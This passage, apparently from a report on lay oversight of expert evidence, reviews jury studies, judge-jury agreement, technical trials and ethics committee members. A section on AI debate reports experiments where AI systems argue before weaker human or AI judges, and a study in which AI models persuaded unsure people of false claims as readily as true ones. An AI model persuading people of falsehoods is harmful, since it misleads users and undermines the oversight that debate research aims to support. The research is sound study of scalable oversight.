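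Errors in the defendant's favour were more common. Forty per cent of jurors agreed that the match was completely irrelevant because many other people could have been the source. Nearly half also agreed that the DNA showed about a 1 per cent chance that somebody else had committed the crime, but some could have reached that figure legitimately by combining the match with other evidence. Kaye and colleagues tried to separate these jurors from those who had committed the prosecutor's fallacy, which mistakes the share of people who would match for the chance that somebody else is guilty. Of the jurors who accepted that the test excluded at least 99 per cent of the population, 55 per cent also accepted the 1 per cent figure, compared with 39 per cent of those who did not accept the exclusion figure and so could not have derived the 1 per cent from it. The 16-point difference is a rough estimate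 of how many committed the fallacy.

The script may explain part of this imbalance. The defence lawyer in the film argued that the match was worthless, while the researchers kept the prosecutor from arguing the opposite fallacy. (According to the National Institute of Justice's *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2005), the prosecutor did argue it, but Kaye and colleagues are clear that they left it out.) Earlier experiments found the relevance fallacy in only 7 to 17 per cent of people. The wording of the evidence matters too. In earlier work on hair evidence, 22 per cent of people committed the prosecutor's fallacy when told there was a 2 per cent chance of a match if the defendant were innocent, but only 5 per cent did when told that 2 per cent of people would match, or about 20,000 in a city of a million.

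Some apparent mistakes may have been reasonable doubts. Only 69 per cent of jurors agreed that the DNA excluded at least 99 per cent of the population, although both experts' figures implied it. Several of those who did not agree distrusted the FBI's database, which came from blood banks, hospitals and paternity cases and was not a random sample. Of the 49 questions that jurors sent to the experts, 10 were about the database, more than on any other subject.

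Jurors who thought 5,071 people was too few also had a point. A type that never appears in a random sample of that size could still plausibly have a true frequency as high as about 3 in 5,071, which would mean 17 men in the town instead of six. Even then, the test would exclude more than 99.9 per cent of people, so the sample's size alone can't justify rejecting the 99 per cent figure. To reject it, a juror would have to believe that the town was very different from the database. Nobody in the film gave evidence of that, but the defence reasonably raised the possibility.

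### What deliberation and the aids changed

The average score rose only slightly after deliberation, from 5.6 to 5.8 out of 8. Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, reports that jurors with less formal education gained the most. They had started lower, so they had more room to improve. No group answered the questions twice without deliberating, so part of the gain may have come from having more time to think.

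Discussion did not help with probability. Before deliberating, 43 per cent of jurors rejected the claim that the DNA showed about a 1 per cent chance that someone else was guilty, but afterwards only 32 per cent did. The proportion who rejected the relevance fallacy stayed at 51 per cent. These results roughly fit the prediction from Condorcet's theorem that groups do better on questions most members get right alone and worse on those most get wrong. Correct answers on the rule about mothers rose from 84 to 89 per cent, as predicted, but correct answers about where mitochondria are found fell from 70 to 67 per cent. Some jurors may have accepted the 1 per cent figure after deliberation because the discussion had persuaded them that the rest of the evidence was strong.

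The aids made less difference than their users believed. Dann and colleagues give the average score out of eight for each condition:

| Aids available | Before deliberation | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.60 | 5.77 |
| Notes | 5.60 | 5.44 |
| Notes and questions | 5.51 | 5.73 |
| Notes and checklist | 5.58 | 5.90 |
| Notes and notebook | 5.88 | 6.00 |
| All of them | 5.60 | 6.14 |

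No aided group did significantly better than the juries with no aids, before or after deliberation. After deliberation, the groups with a checklist, a notebook or all the aids scored significantly higher than the group with notes alone. That comparison may overstate the aids' benefit, because the notes-only group's score had fallen. Jurors with a checklist averaged only 0.13 of a question more than jurors with no aids.

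Some evidence still suggests that the notebook and checklist helped. Jurors in the two notebook conditions outscored everyone else after deliberation, and the group with all the aids scored highest even though it happened to include six of the ten jurors who had not finished high school. Jurors who said they had used the notebook or checklist also did better than those who hadn't, after the researchers allowed for education, but more diligent jurors may have been more likely to use them. Only two juries tried to work through the checklist together, and both gave up about halfway.

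Taking notes and asking questions had no measurable effect on understanding. Of the jurors who could ask questions, 22 per cent did, and three-quarters of those said the main benefit was a better understanding of the evidence. Jurors who asked questions had taken about 13 courses in science and mathematics on average, compared with 9 for those who didn't. Most of the silent jurors saw no need to ask, and a few said they didn't understand enough to do so. Allowing questions may therefore be least helpful to the jurors who most need an explanation. Dann and colleagues suggest that the notebook and checklist worked better because they supplied expert guidance, whereas notes and questions depend on the juror's own initiative.

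A longer trial might have shown a larger effect. Jurors valued notes mainly as an aid to memory, and a 70-minute film tests memory less than the two to four days such a trial would normally take. The stakes were also lower, since nobody would go to prison. Fourteen of the sixty juries (23 per cent) failed to agree, compared with about 6 per cent in large state courts, perhaps because jurors felt less pressure to reach a verdict. The defence also had its own expert, who had access to the same database as the FBI and could say exactly what the official figure left out. Many oversight bodies, by contrast, hear only from the people they oversee, who also decide which data to show them.

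### When an expert's science is flawed

Both experts in the robbery trial were competent, so the experiment could not show whether lay people would notice bad science. Many would lack the background to do so. Hans cites a national survey in which only 60 per cent of American adults could identify the value of a control group, the people in a study who do not get the treatment. American courts rely on cross-examination and opposing experts to expose weaknesses that jurors would otherwise miss.

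Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera tested the effect of opposing experts by giving members of the public a written trial in which a defence expert presented either good or poor research. Some participants also read testimony from an opposing expert for the prosecution. Hans recounts that the opposing expert made participants more sceptical of the research whether it was good or poor. A useful opponent would have made them doubt the poor research more than the good. Participants returned more guilty verdicts whenever the prosecution had an expert, whether or not that expert criticised the defence expert's methods. They did notice some difference in the quality of the research, but the opposing expert didn't help them act on it.

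General scepticism can do more harm than good when most expert evidence is sound. Suppose that 80 of every 100 reports reaching a committee are sound and 20 are flawed, and that an opposing expert makes the committee reject an extra tenth of each kind. It then rejects eight more sound reports and two more flawed ones. The committee is better off only if accepting a flawed report does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. That might be true of a report on a dangerous drug, but it is unlikely for most of what a committee reads.

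The result counts against the idea that lay people benefit when one expert makes a specific criticism of the other, a prediction drawn from Goldman's account of how novices choose between experts. It may not settle the matter, because a transcript gives readers little sense of how an expert copes under challenge. Live questioning may not help either, since in another experiment by Kovera and colleagues, which Hans also describes, cross-examination did not make students better at distinguishing good research from bad.

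Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett had more encouraging results with fingerprints. In their experiment, a prosecution expert matched a print from the crime scene to the defendant, and a defence expert replied in one of several ways. The defence expert could cancel out the effect of the match by saying that the print was too poor to support any firm conclusion, or that it excluded the defendant. Saying that the method in general had a substantial error rate was less effective.

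One explanation is that jurors find it easier to use a claim about the print in front of them than a claim about fingerprinting in general. But general criticism can work too. Hans cites a 2024 experiment on firearms evidence by Garrett and two colleagues, in which a defence expert reduced the effect of the prosecution's testimony by describing research on the technique's limits.

Mitchell and Garrett's results show that an opposing expert can stop a lay audience from relying on the other side's expert. Unlike Levett and Kovera's results, they don't show whether the audience can tell when it should rely on an expert. A defence expert who said that the print excluded the defendant would probably have been just as persuasive even if the print had been the defendant's.

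The same evidence can also seem stronger or weaker depending on how an expert presents it. According to Hans, people find a match more impressive when they hear its probability as 0.001 than as 1 in 1,000. People who are less comfortable with numbers are less likely to recognise that a 10 per cent risk of violence by a psychiatric patient is the same as 10 in 100. An organisation that writes its own reports could exploit this without stating anything false. Lay overseers could partly protect themselves by asking for every important figure in both forms.

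Training does not reliably stop people from favouring evidence that supports their views. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty were each more convinced by a study of whether it deters crime when the findings matched their own position. Hans describes similar results among law students and state judges, who rated social science more highly when it agreed with their views on capital punishment. On climate change, people who knew more about science were more biased in how they read the evidence. These results weaken the assumption that expert overseers will be more impartial, but they don't favour lay overseers either, because lay people showed the same bias.

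### Predicting which findings will hold up

Lay people may be able to recognise an implausible result even if they can't say what is wrong with the method. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers tested this in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (2020). They gave 233 people without doctorates in psychology descriptions of 27 well-known findings from studies that other scientists had since repeated. They then asked which findings had replicated, meaning that the repeated study gave the same result.

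The participants were right 59 per cent of the time. When they also learned how strong the original statistical evidence was, their accuracy rose to 67 per cent. This supports having lay overseers ask for the statistics, provided someone explains what they mean.

A committee would probably gain less accuracy from voting on technical findings than Condorcet's theorem suggests, because most members will believe a false finding if it sounds like common sense.

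Lay people are also unusually well placed to judge social science, because they have spent their lives watching how others behave. They have no comparable experience with reactors or new drugs. And the participants read short, neutral descriptions, whereas an overseer usually hears about a finding from someone who wants it accepted.

### Judging debates between AI systems

AI safety researchers have run a version of the opposing-expert experiment in which the experts are AI systems. Two systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either picks one. The researchers hope that a false answer will be harder to defend than to expose, which would let people supervise systems that know more than they do.

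Khan and colleagues reported an influential early success in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their judges answered questions about stories they had not read, while the debaters had the full text and could quote from it. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which suggests that skill in arguing helped the honest side more than the dishonest one.

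These judges could have understood the document, but they didn't have it. If a debater quotes a line in which a character leaves the house, anyone can see that it contradicts the claim that she stayed at home. But much technical evidence takes expertise to understand. A person who can't program, for example, gains little from seeing the line of code that supposedly contains the error.

Debate has done less well when the judge lacked skill. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Rein in which AI systems debated about computer code before human judges with no coding experience. The findings were mostly negative. The paper also discusses earlier tests in which weaker AI models judged stronger ones. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate was not significantly better than asking the judge the question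 directly. The paper cites an argument by Irving and Askell that debate will help only judges who have some minimum level of ability. Nobody has established what that level is for people, and it probably varies by subject.

Weaker AI models are cheaper and more convenient than human judges, but they may be poor substitutes. In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues reported that humans correct their judgments through debate but weaker AI models do not. If that holds more widely, experiments with AI judges will tend to understate what people can gain from a debate. It would not explain the poor results on computer code, where the judges were human.

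In the story experiments, both debaters had the whole text, so neither could hide a damaging passage from the other. An organisation under oversight can often hide damaging records, and an opponent who has not seen them may be unable to expose a false claim, however well they argue. The judges also had no career or friendship at risk by siding against a debater.

People seem to have much less protection against false claims when the persuader has no opponent. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), researchers had AI models try to persuade people of either true or false claims. When people were unsure of their original answer, the models were equally persuasive whether the claim was true or false. False claims were relatively less persuasive only among people who were already confident of the truth. One of the experiments compared AI models with human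 persuaders and found that being right helped the models less than it helped the humans. The researchers suggest that the advantage of being right may shrink further as AI systems become more persuasive.

This seems to conflict with Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters led to better judgments. The tasks differed, but a likely reason is that each debater faced an opponent who had the same text and tried to expose the debater's mistakes. An assistant talking to one person has no such opponent, and the person's own confidence is a poor substitute. People were at least 90 per cent confident in only 21 per cent of their initial answers, and 45 per cent of those answers were wrong.

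## Studies of real juries in technical trials

In a trial, anyone trying to persuade the jury faces an opponent. Real jurors also decide cases with money or liberty at stake, and no experiment can reproduce those stakes. Because nobody can look up the correct verdict, researchers have mostly compared the jury's verdict with someone else's opinion of the same case.

### What the judge would have decided

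In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American trial judges to report how they would have decided cases that juries were deciding in their courtrooms. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) reports that their criminal sample covered 3,576 trials. Judge and jury agreed in 78 per cent of them. In 19 per cent the judge would have convicted a defendant whom the jury acquitted, and the reverse happened in only 3 per cent. *The Performance of the American Civil Jury* (Vidmar, 1998) reports that judge and jury also agreed on who should win in 78 per cent of more than 4,000 civil trials. The disagreements in the civil trials favoured plaintiffs and defendants about equally.

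The criminal agreement rate is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most defendants are convicted. Judges would have convicted in 83 per cent of trials, and juries convicted in 67 per cent. If both had reached verdicts at those rates without considering the evidence, they would still have agreed 61 per cent of the time (0.83 × 0.67 + 0.17 × 0.33). The civil rate is better evidence that judges and juries assessed the evidence similarly. Plaintiffs won 49 per cent of the civil jury trials in a 1992 sample that Vidmar cites, and at that rate chance agreement would be only about 50 per cent.

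Eisenberg and colleagues repeated the criminal study on a smaller scale in 2000 and 2001, with 318 trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. Judges and juries agreed in 75 per cent of trials overall, ranging from 64 per cent in Washington to 89 per cent in Phoenix. Prosecutors in different cities may take different kinds of cases to trial, so the higher rate in Phoenix doesn't mean its juries are better.

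Kalven and Zeisel relied solely on judges' explanations of why juries disagreed with them. In the later study by Eisenberg and colleagues, both jurors and judges rated the strength of the evidence from 1 to 7. Where judges rated it 4, juries convicted about half of the time and judges would have convicted 65 per cent of the time. Where judges rated it 5, the figures were nearly 80 per cent for juries and over 90 per cent for judges. The pattern was similar when the jurors' ratings were used instead. Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that juries want stronger proof than judges do before they convict. In terms of the threshold calculation, a judge and jury may estimate the same chance of guilt but disagree on the verdict because the jury is more concerned about convicting an innocent person.

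Values probably do not fully explain why judges and juries disagree. The encyclopedia article *Jury* reports that Kalven and Zeisel attributed 21 per cent of disagreements to values alone, 34 per cent to different conclusions about the facts, and 45 per cent to a mixture of the two. So judge and jury read the evidence differently in about four out of five disagreements, at least in the judges' opinion.

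### Does disagreement rise with complexity?

Hans and other defenders of the jury argue that failure to understand the evidence is not the main reason for these disagreements. If it were, judge and jury should disagree more often when the evidence is hard to follow. Heuer and Penrod (1994), in *Trial Complexity*, examined 75 civil and 85 criminal trials before 103 judges and distinguished complex evidence, complex law and sheer quantity of information. None of the three had a significant relationship with agreement. Eisenberg and colleagues also found little sign of one. Their figures for agreement, by how complex the judge or the jurors thought the evidence was, are:

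| Complexity of the evidence | Rated by the judge | Rated by the jurors |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 76% of 172 trials | 84% of 45 trials |
| Medium | 81% of 104 trials | 75% of 214 trials |
| High | 54% of 13 trials | 81% of 16 trials |

The bottom row matters most for technical oversight. Judge and jury agreed in only 7 of the 13 trials that judges found highly complex. If the true rate were 78 per cent, as in the judges' other cases, a result this low would occur only about one time in twenty. With so few trials, the drop could still be due to chance, and agreement shows no such drop when trials are grouped by the jurors' ratings instead. But a sample of ordinary felony trials can't rule out a serious problem in the hardest cases.

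Heuer and Penrod's civil trials give another reason for caution. Vidmar reports that judge and jury agreed in 63 per cent of the 67 trials that Heuer and Penrod could compare. Given the sample size, the true figure could plausibly be between 51 and 75 per cent, which is still below Kalven and Zeisel's 78. The judges had chosen some of the trials for their complexity, but this does not seem to explain the lower figure, because the complex trials produced no more disagreement than the simple ones.

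A more basic objection is that most judges are also lay people in science. Hans cites a finding that only 7.35 per cent of US federal judges majored in science or technology at college. A judge and a jury who both misunderstand an expert may still agree. Suppose that in simple cases each is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, so that they agree 82 per cent of the time. Suppose also that in 30 per cent of complex cases a polished but mistaken expert fools them both, and that in the rest they do as well as in simple cases. In complex cases each is then right only 63 per cent of the time, but they agree 87 per cent of the time.

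Some evidence suggests that judges and lay people make the same mistakes. Vidmar describes experiments in which Gary Wells gave purely statistical evidence to 740 students and 111 experienced trial judges. Neither group gave it significant weight, even when mathematically it should have counted. The judge-jury studies therefore support only the conclusion that replacing juries with judges would change a minority of verdicts. They can't show how often a domain expert would have disagreed with both.

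### Verdicts and doctors' opinions

Medical negligence cases let researchers compare juries' verdicts with the judgments of domain experts, because insurers ask doctors to review the care privately before deciding whether to settle. The jury never sees these reviews. Vidmar describes a New Jersey study by Mark Taragin and four colleagues, who obtained the reviews for 8,231 cases, of which 988 went to a jury. Plaintiffs won 24 per cent of the trials. They tended to win where the doctors had found negligence and to lose where the doctors had found none, while cases in which the doctors were unsure went both ways.

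In a smaller study of one hospital, by Henry Farber and Michelle White, twenty-six cases went to a jury, and doctors had a clear opinion of the care in fifteen of them. They thought it good in thirteen and bad in two, and the jury's verdict matched their opinion every time. This is limited evidence, because a jury that always sided with the hospital would have matched the doctors in thirteen of the fifteen. Vidmar notes that many jurors hold attitudes that favour defendants, which may explain some of the agreement.

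The insurers' doctors may also have been biased towards their colleagues, although the pattern was similar in Florida, where doctors working for the researchers reviewed the records. Plaintiffs there won 24 of the 37 cases that went to trial. These studies are the best available evidence that juries can reach the same conclusions as experts on a technical subject. But in these cases each side can usually find a doctor to explain what went wrong with one patient, which is easier to follow than a dispute about whether a chemical causes cancer at all.

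Other benchmarks are less useful. Vidmar reports that plaintiffs in federal courts won less often before juries than before judges sitting alone, but juries and judges probably heard different kinds of cases. Appeals in patent cases offer only a limited check by specialists, because appeal courts defer to a jury's findings of fact and so can uphold a verdict that is wrong.

### Recordings from Arizona jury rooms

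A verdict gives little idea of how the jury reached it. The Arizona Supreme Court let Shari Diamond and her colleagues film jury deliberations, on condition that only the researchers would see the tapes. According to the American Bar Foundation (2007), 95 per cent of jurors agreed to take part.

Arizona lets jurors send written questions to witnesses, which was unusual at the time. Judges and lawyers in a national survey reported that courts had allowed such questions in 15 per cent of state trials and 11 per cent of federal ones. In *Juror Questions During Trial*, Diamond, Rose and colleagues (2006) studied all 829 questions from fifty civil trials, alongside film of the testimony and deliberations. Jurors used almost half of the questions to check one account against another, and very few to argue a point. One juror asked the height of a man whom an expert had used as a stand-in for the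 plaintiff when reconstructing an accident. The reconstruction would be worth less if the man's height was very different from the plaintiff's.

Jurors addressed 257 of the questions to experts. Hans reports that only 5.8 per cent of these were about credentials or experience, while a third were about causation. Others were about the basis for the expert's conclusions. Diamond took this to mean that jurors were working through the content of the testimony, not just judging the expert.

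During deliberations, jurors who seemed to understand the evidence best helped the others and tended to have the most influence. A jury can therefore do better than Condorcet's theorem suggests, provided its members recognise who understands the evidence best. The recordings can't fully show whether they do, because the researchers judged understanding from what jurors said, and a fluent juror with a wrong idea might sound well informed to both researchers and fellow jurors.

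The trials were also less demanding for jurors than the word "expert" may suggest. The ABA Journal's *A Peek into the Jury Room* describes them as mostly car-injury cases. In harder cases, though, jurors may rely on experts' credentials. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed 54 people a filmed trial about whether industrial chemicals had given a worker cancer. The worker's expert made the same points either in plain words or in jargon such as "hepatomegalocytosis". Better credentials made him more persuasive only when he used the jargon.

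Participants in that experiment did not deliberate or see any cross-examination, so its results may overstate how much credentials matter in court. Jurors in Arizona asked few questions about credentials, but they may still have considered them. Lawyers normally ask their own experts about their careers at the start, which leaves jurors little to add.

### Thirteen difficult trials

In *Civil Juries and Complex Cases* (1993), the legal sociologist Richard Lempert examined trials much harder than a typical car accident case. According to Hans, Lempert found thirteen long or technical trials in which scholars or journalists had seriously investigated how the jury coped. The subjects included asbestos, polluted groundwater, trade secrets and junk bonds. Lempert rated eleven of the verdicts as highly or moderately defensible and two as low in defensibility.

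"Defensible" is a weaker standard than "correct", and the ratings were one scholar's judgment of a few trials that had attracted attention. Still, the cases help explain how jurors can reach a sensible verdict without mastering the science. The chemistry in the trade secrets case seemed to mystify the jurors, but Lempert thought a fair verdict didn't require a chemist's understanding of it. Vidmar gives the example of a woman who became incontinent after surgery on a nerve to her bladder. Jurors heard more than a week of conflicting testimony about nerves and test results, but the case depended on whether her doctors had warned her of the risk, and the medical files suggested they had.

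Some trials do depend on the technical evidence. According to Vidmar, Lempert reviewed twelve trials and thought that in two of them only an expert could adequately understand the expert testimony. Arthur Austin interviewed two juries that had heard the same antitrust case and concluded that they understood the basic facts but little of the economics.

One of the two verdicts Lempert rated low came from a case brought by several people with asbestosis, a lung disease caused by asbestos. Some were much sicker than others. Their expert testified that the disease is progressive, so the jury awarded damages on the assumption that all of them would become as ill as the sickest. In fact the disease varies a good deal from person to person, but the defence called no witness to explain this.

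The groundwater trial concerned two town wells in Woburn, Massachusetts. Several children living near the wells had developed leukaemia, and their families blamed chemicals from land owned by two companies, W. R. Grace and Beatrice. The judge divided the case into phases, and in the first the jury had to decide only whether the companies had polluted the wells. After four months of evidence, the six jurors received four written questions about each company. One asked for the month and year when each chemical from Grace's land had first made a substantial contribution to the pollution. Another asked when such a contribution had first resulted from Grace's negligence.

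After nine and a half days of deliberation, the jury cleared Beatrice and found Grace negligent, but its answers about Grace contradicted one another. The judge threw out the verdict against Grace and ordered a new trial, and Grace settled for about $8 million. Pacelle (1986), in *Contaminated Verdict*, interviewed five jurors and found that the whole jury had misunderstood one of the questions. Hans adds that the jury had asked the judge to explain it and received a confusing answer.

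Pacelle blames the wording, while Grace's lawyer thought the science was too complicated for a lay jury. Both explanations have some merit. An expert for the families said the pollutants had taken about three years to reach the wells, and Grace's side said about 25. Many jurors found it almost impossible to choose between the experts, so even a clearly worded question about dates would have been hard to answer. *The Argument Against Polyfurcation of Complex Trials* adds that dividing the case into small pieces kept jurors from seeing how events fitted together. In reply to similar complaints, Beatrice's lawyer said that months of medical evidence would be pointless if the company had not polluted the water.

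Perhaps the most troubling case for supporters of the jury involved Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that some families blamed for birth defects. Joseph Sanders interviewed jurors from a trial that a family had won, though Vidmar concedes that the verdict was very arguably inconsistent with the science. Jurors with more education could summarise the evidence better, but the jury as a whole seemed not to have fully understood the case. Sanders attributed much of this to the defence's presentation and the judge's instructions. Those instructions, together with the rules on using research articles in court, had pointed jurors towards misleading animal studies.

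Hans makes a similar point about the asbestos and groundwater trials, where she mainly blames lawyers and judges. That is fair to the jurors, who worked hard with what they had. But lay people depend much more than experts on others to supply missing facts. A lung specialist on the asbestos jury would have known that the disease varies, whether or not the defence mentioned it.

### What a court provides

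Courts go to great lengths to supply such facts. Each side has a strong motive to find what the other would prefer to leave out, and the law lets it demand documents and question witnesses under oath. In the year before the Woburn trial, by one lawyer's count, the parties questioned 130 witnesses and collected about 24,000 pages of documents. A company director who relies on management's reports has no comparable process. Even in court, experts often face no opposing expert from the same general field. Cooper and colleagues cite a survey of 529 civil trials in which 86 per cent had expert testimony but only 57 per cent had such opposing experts.

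The judge also controls what reaches the jury. Rules of evidence keep out some unreliable claims, and each lawyer can object when the other strays. But these rules can also direct attention to the wrong studies, as they did in the Bendectin trial. Lawyers also try harder to be clear when there is a jury. In research that Vidmar cites, they said they cut and simplified their evidence for juries but not for judges sitting alone.

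Jurors usually have a narrow question to answer, such as whether a company's negligence caused an injury, and don't have to decide how the company should run its factories. They also have a rule to follow when they can't decide whom to believe, because the law puts the burden of proof on one side. In a civil trial, a jury that considers the evidence evenly balanced should find against the plaintiff. A safety committee that can't tell whether a product is dangerous may have no such rule, and whether it should approve the product then depends on its decision threshold.

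Finally, jurors can concentrate on a single case, often for days and occasionally for months, though that time could be better used. Hans notes that judges in patent cases routinely receive tutorials on the technology, usually arranged by the parties, while jurors generally do not. When the Federal Judicial Center made a video to introduce jurors to the patent system, a small study found that it greatly increased their knowledge, but some patent lawyers objected that the video was biased towards the patent office's view. Any body that trains its lay members faces the same problem, particularly if the organisation it oversees writes the training material.

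Jurors need never deal with the parties again after the trial, so they have little to lose by finding against either side. But they also take their experience with them, and the next jury starts without it. A standing committee can improve from one case to the next, though only if somebody tells its members how their earlier decisions turned out.

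## Recordings of ethics committees and interviews with their members

Research ethics committees are permanent, and some of their lay members serve for many years, but they seldom learn how their decisions turned out. Researchers assessing the committees have no record of outcomes either, so they rely on recordings of a few meetings, notes from a few more, and a larger number of surveys and interviews in which members describe their own work.

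### Who speaks at a meeting

Charles Lidz, a professor of psychiatry, and his colleagues taped 20 meetings of IRBs, the American ethics committees, at ten of the largest medical research centres in the United States. Usually, a primary reviewer reads an application closely and presents it to the committee, often with a second or third reviewer, and the other members may comment.

In *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012) analysed the 17 meetings that community members attended, and interviewed 15 community members and 152 other members and staff. American boards generally use "community member" to mean a member with no tie to the institution, and most of these members are lay. The other three meetings presumably had no community member present, which the law allows. A board can't meet without a nonscientist, but that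 person may be one of the institution's own employees, according to *Who, exactly, needs to be in attendance*, a guide from UAMS, a medical university in Arkansas.

Community members were seldom primary reviewers and were hesitant about the job. As second or third reviewers, they participated less than other members in those roles but were more likely to raise confidentiality issues. They played a much greater role when they were not assigned as reviewers, and then they talked more about what the consent form disclosed.

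One likely reason is that a reviewer has to give an opinion on the whole application, including the science, while an unassigned member can choose what to comment on. An early report on the project, *An Observational Descriptive Study of IRB Decision Making* (Lidz, Candilis and colleagues, 2009), quotes a lay member who thought that lay people, pharmacists, lawyers and nurses should only be secondary reviewers. A lawyer on one board couldn't make sense of the medical side and concentrated on whether the consent form was fair about the risks. A board that wants to hear from its lay members may therefore do better to ask them to comment on every application than to make them present a few.

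Most members, lay or not, say little in meetings. *The Silent Majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012) used data from meetings at eight leading medical centres and found that the chair and the primary reviewer contributed substantially to the discussion of each application, while the other members contributed very little. Some surveys have found that boards average 15 members or more, although the law requires only five. Candilis and colleagues suggest that smaller boards might review studies just as well.

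Smaller boards wouldn't necessarily weaken the lay voice, since one nonscientist is 7 per cent of a board of 15 and 20 per cent of a board of five. But how much members speak can't show whether the quiet ones are dispensable, because a member who speaks once a year may catch a serious problem. Silence can also mean that there was nothing to discuss. *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, an article on measuring boards' quality, points out that some proposals are straightforward, though it also warns that a few voices often dominate because of their authority, expertise or personality.

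Panels that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on medical devices aren't ethics committees, but they show a similar pattern. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* reports word counts from 49 meetings. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, biostatisticians spoke on average 373 more words than doctors, and other members who weren't doctors spoke 213 fewer than doctors. Women spoke 187 fewer words than men even after adjustment for profession, so a lack of relevant knowledge is unlikely to be the only reason some members are quiet.

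Medical members of IRBs also take a good deal on trust. One reviewer told Lidz's team that when the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded a study, the doctors on the board largely accepted the science because many good minds had already examined it. Another looked up unfamiliar drugs on the internet and relied on the board's cancer specialist to answer questions. In *Do IRB Meetings Follow the Common Rule*, Lidz says that a cardiologist probably doesn't know enough to judge the risks of a kidney study, though a sociologist would know even less. He would like boards to have more specialists and to send some reviews to outside experts. If he is right, comparing a board's doctors with its lay members understates what a domain expert could add.

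### What the boards left out

Lidz's team also checked 104 applications from the taped meetings against the criteria that US rules tell boards to consider. Where an application didn't deal adequately with a criterion, the team looked for any discussion of it at the meeting. Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions* reports the results, from which one can work out how often neither the application nor the board covered the point:

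| Criterion | Adequate in the application | Discussed, when the application was inadequate | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping risks low | 22 of 104 | 65 of 82 | 16% |
| Weighing risks against benefits | 13 of 104 | 39 of 91 | 50% |
| Choosing participants fairly | About half | 40% | About 30% |

By contrast, informed consent came up in 98 per cent of reviews. Lay members concentrate on consent, which is the subject boards are least likely to overlook. They may still improve the forms. An older study that the National Academies summarise found that consent forms and procedures accounted for the largest share of the changes boards required. But adding a lay member who reads the consent form closely will not fill the gaps shown in the table.

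Lay members could help with one of those gaps. Lidz found that researchers sometimes excluded whole groups of people without explaining why, and that boards often didn't question it. Anyone can ask why a trial leaves out children, even if it takes a specialist to judge the answer. It is much harder to judge whether anyone will learn anything from a study, and Lidz thought that boards tended to take the benefit for granted. The doctors had missed these points too, so the fault was not mainly the lay members'. Lidz was impressed by how serious the discussions were, and he suggested that the chair keep a checklist. A checklist would take less effort than recruiting more members of either kind.

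English committees work a little differently because the researcher often attends. At the meetings Morton observed, two members who had read the application closely led a first discussion, and the chair collected questions. The researcher then came in to answer them, and the committee decided afterwards.

Morton counted the themes that came up in the notes and interviews. Moral reflection and emotion appeared 32 times, concern that the research should be worthwhile 31 times, the study's design 21 times, and members' trust or distrust of the researcher 19 times. Concerns about language appeared only 7 times, which is surprising if plain language is lay members' main contribution. But the counts don't separate lay members from experts, and language may have come up less because a committee can settle the wording of a leaflet quickly.

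The frequent judgments about trust are encouraging for lay members because meeting the researcher gives them a chance to use what Collins and Evans call discrimination, the ability to judge scientists without knowing much of the science. But a meeting also favors researchers who are confident and likeable. Morton's study did not test whether the researchers whom members trusted went on to behave better than the others.

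### What members say about their own work

In 2000 Sohini Sengupta and Bernard Lo interviewed 32 unaffiliated or nonscientist members from 11 American boards. Relias Media's *IRBs' lay members want more education, respect* reports that 94 per cent described working with the board's scientists as a positive experience, and 88 per cent had occasionally experienced disrespect or intimidation. Those percentages represent about 30 and 28 people, so at least 26 must have reported both.

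One member with a background in research asked whether two patients' bad reactions to a drug might have occurred because they had not taken it as instructed. The others looked at him as if he had "just landed from Krypton" and went on with their conversation. The question seems reasonable, and the member apparently knew something about the drug. A board that ignores a good question from someone it regards as lay loses the benefit of having that person there.

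Most of the 32 members thought they made a real contribution, especially by making consent forms clearer. Few had much preparation. Seven had a formal orientation, which ranged from an hour's conversation to half a day with the materials. Insufficient training may therefore explain some of the members' weakness on technical matters, but even several days of orientation wouldn't teach anyone to assess a cancer trial.

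Allison, Abbott and Wichman (2008), in *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH*, surveyed NIH board members of all kinds and received replies from about 25 nonscientists and 84 scientists. Nearly three-quarters of the nonscientists regarded reviewing the consent document as their primary duty. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research*, which compares several of these studies, notes that the NIH's nonscientists reported contributing actively and thought the other members listened to them, while lay members at academic medical centres felt ill prepared and not respected.

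Much of this difference may come from the boards themselves. Between 2007 and 2009, Klitzman interviewed 46 people connected with IRBs for *Institutional Review Board Community Members* (2012). Some boards asked community members only to read consent forms, while others made them primary reviewers. One board postponed its decision on any study whose consent form the community members found unclear. Its chair explained that doctors know what all the words mean and so can't easily read a form as a patient would.

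Most of Klitzman's interviewees were chairs or administrators, and only one of the seven ordinary members he recruited was a nonscientist. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how insiders see lay members than of how lay members see themselves. Insiders generally said they valued their community members, but a chair would be expected to tell an interviewer that whether or not it was true.

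Stephanie Solomon Cargill compared nonscientists on ethics committees with members of community advisory boards, which advise researchers about the population they want to study. According to Tumilty and colleagues' summary of the results, the nonscientists saw themselves as lacking expertise, while the community advisers saw themselves as experts on their own community and experience. Both groups may have known equally little about the science, but only the advisers had a subject on which they expected the scientists to listen to them.

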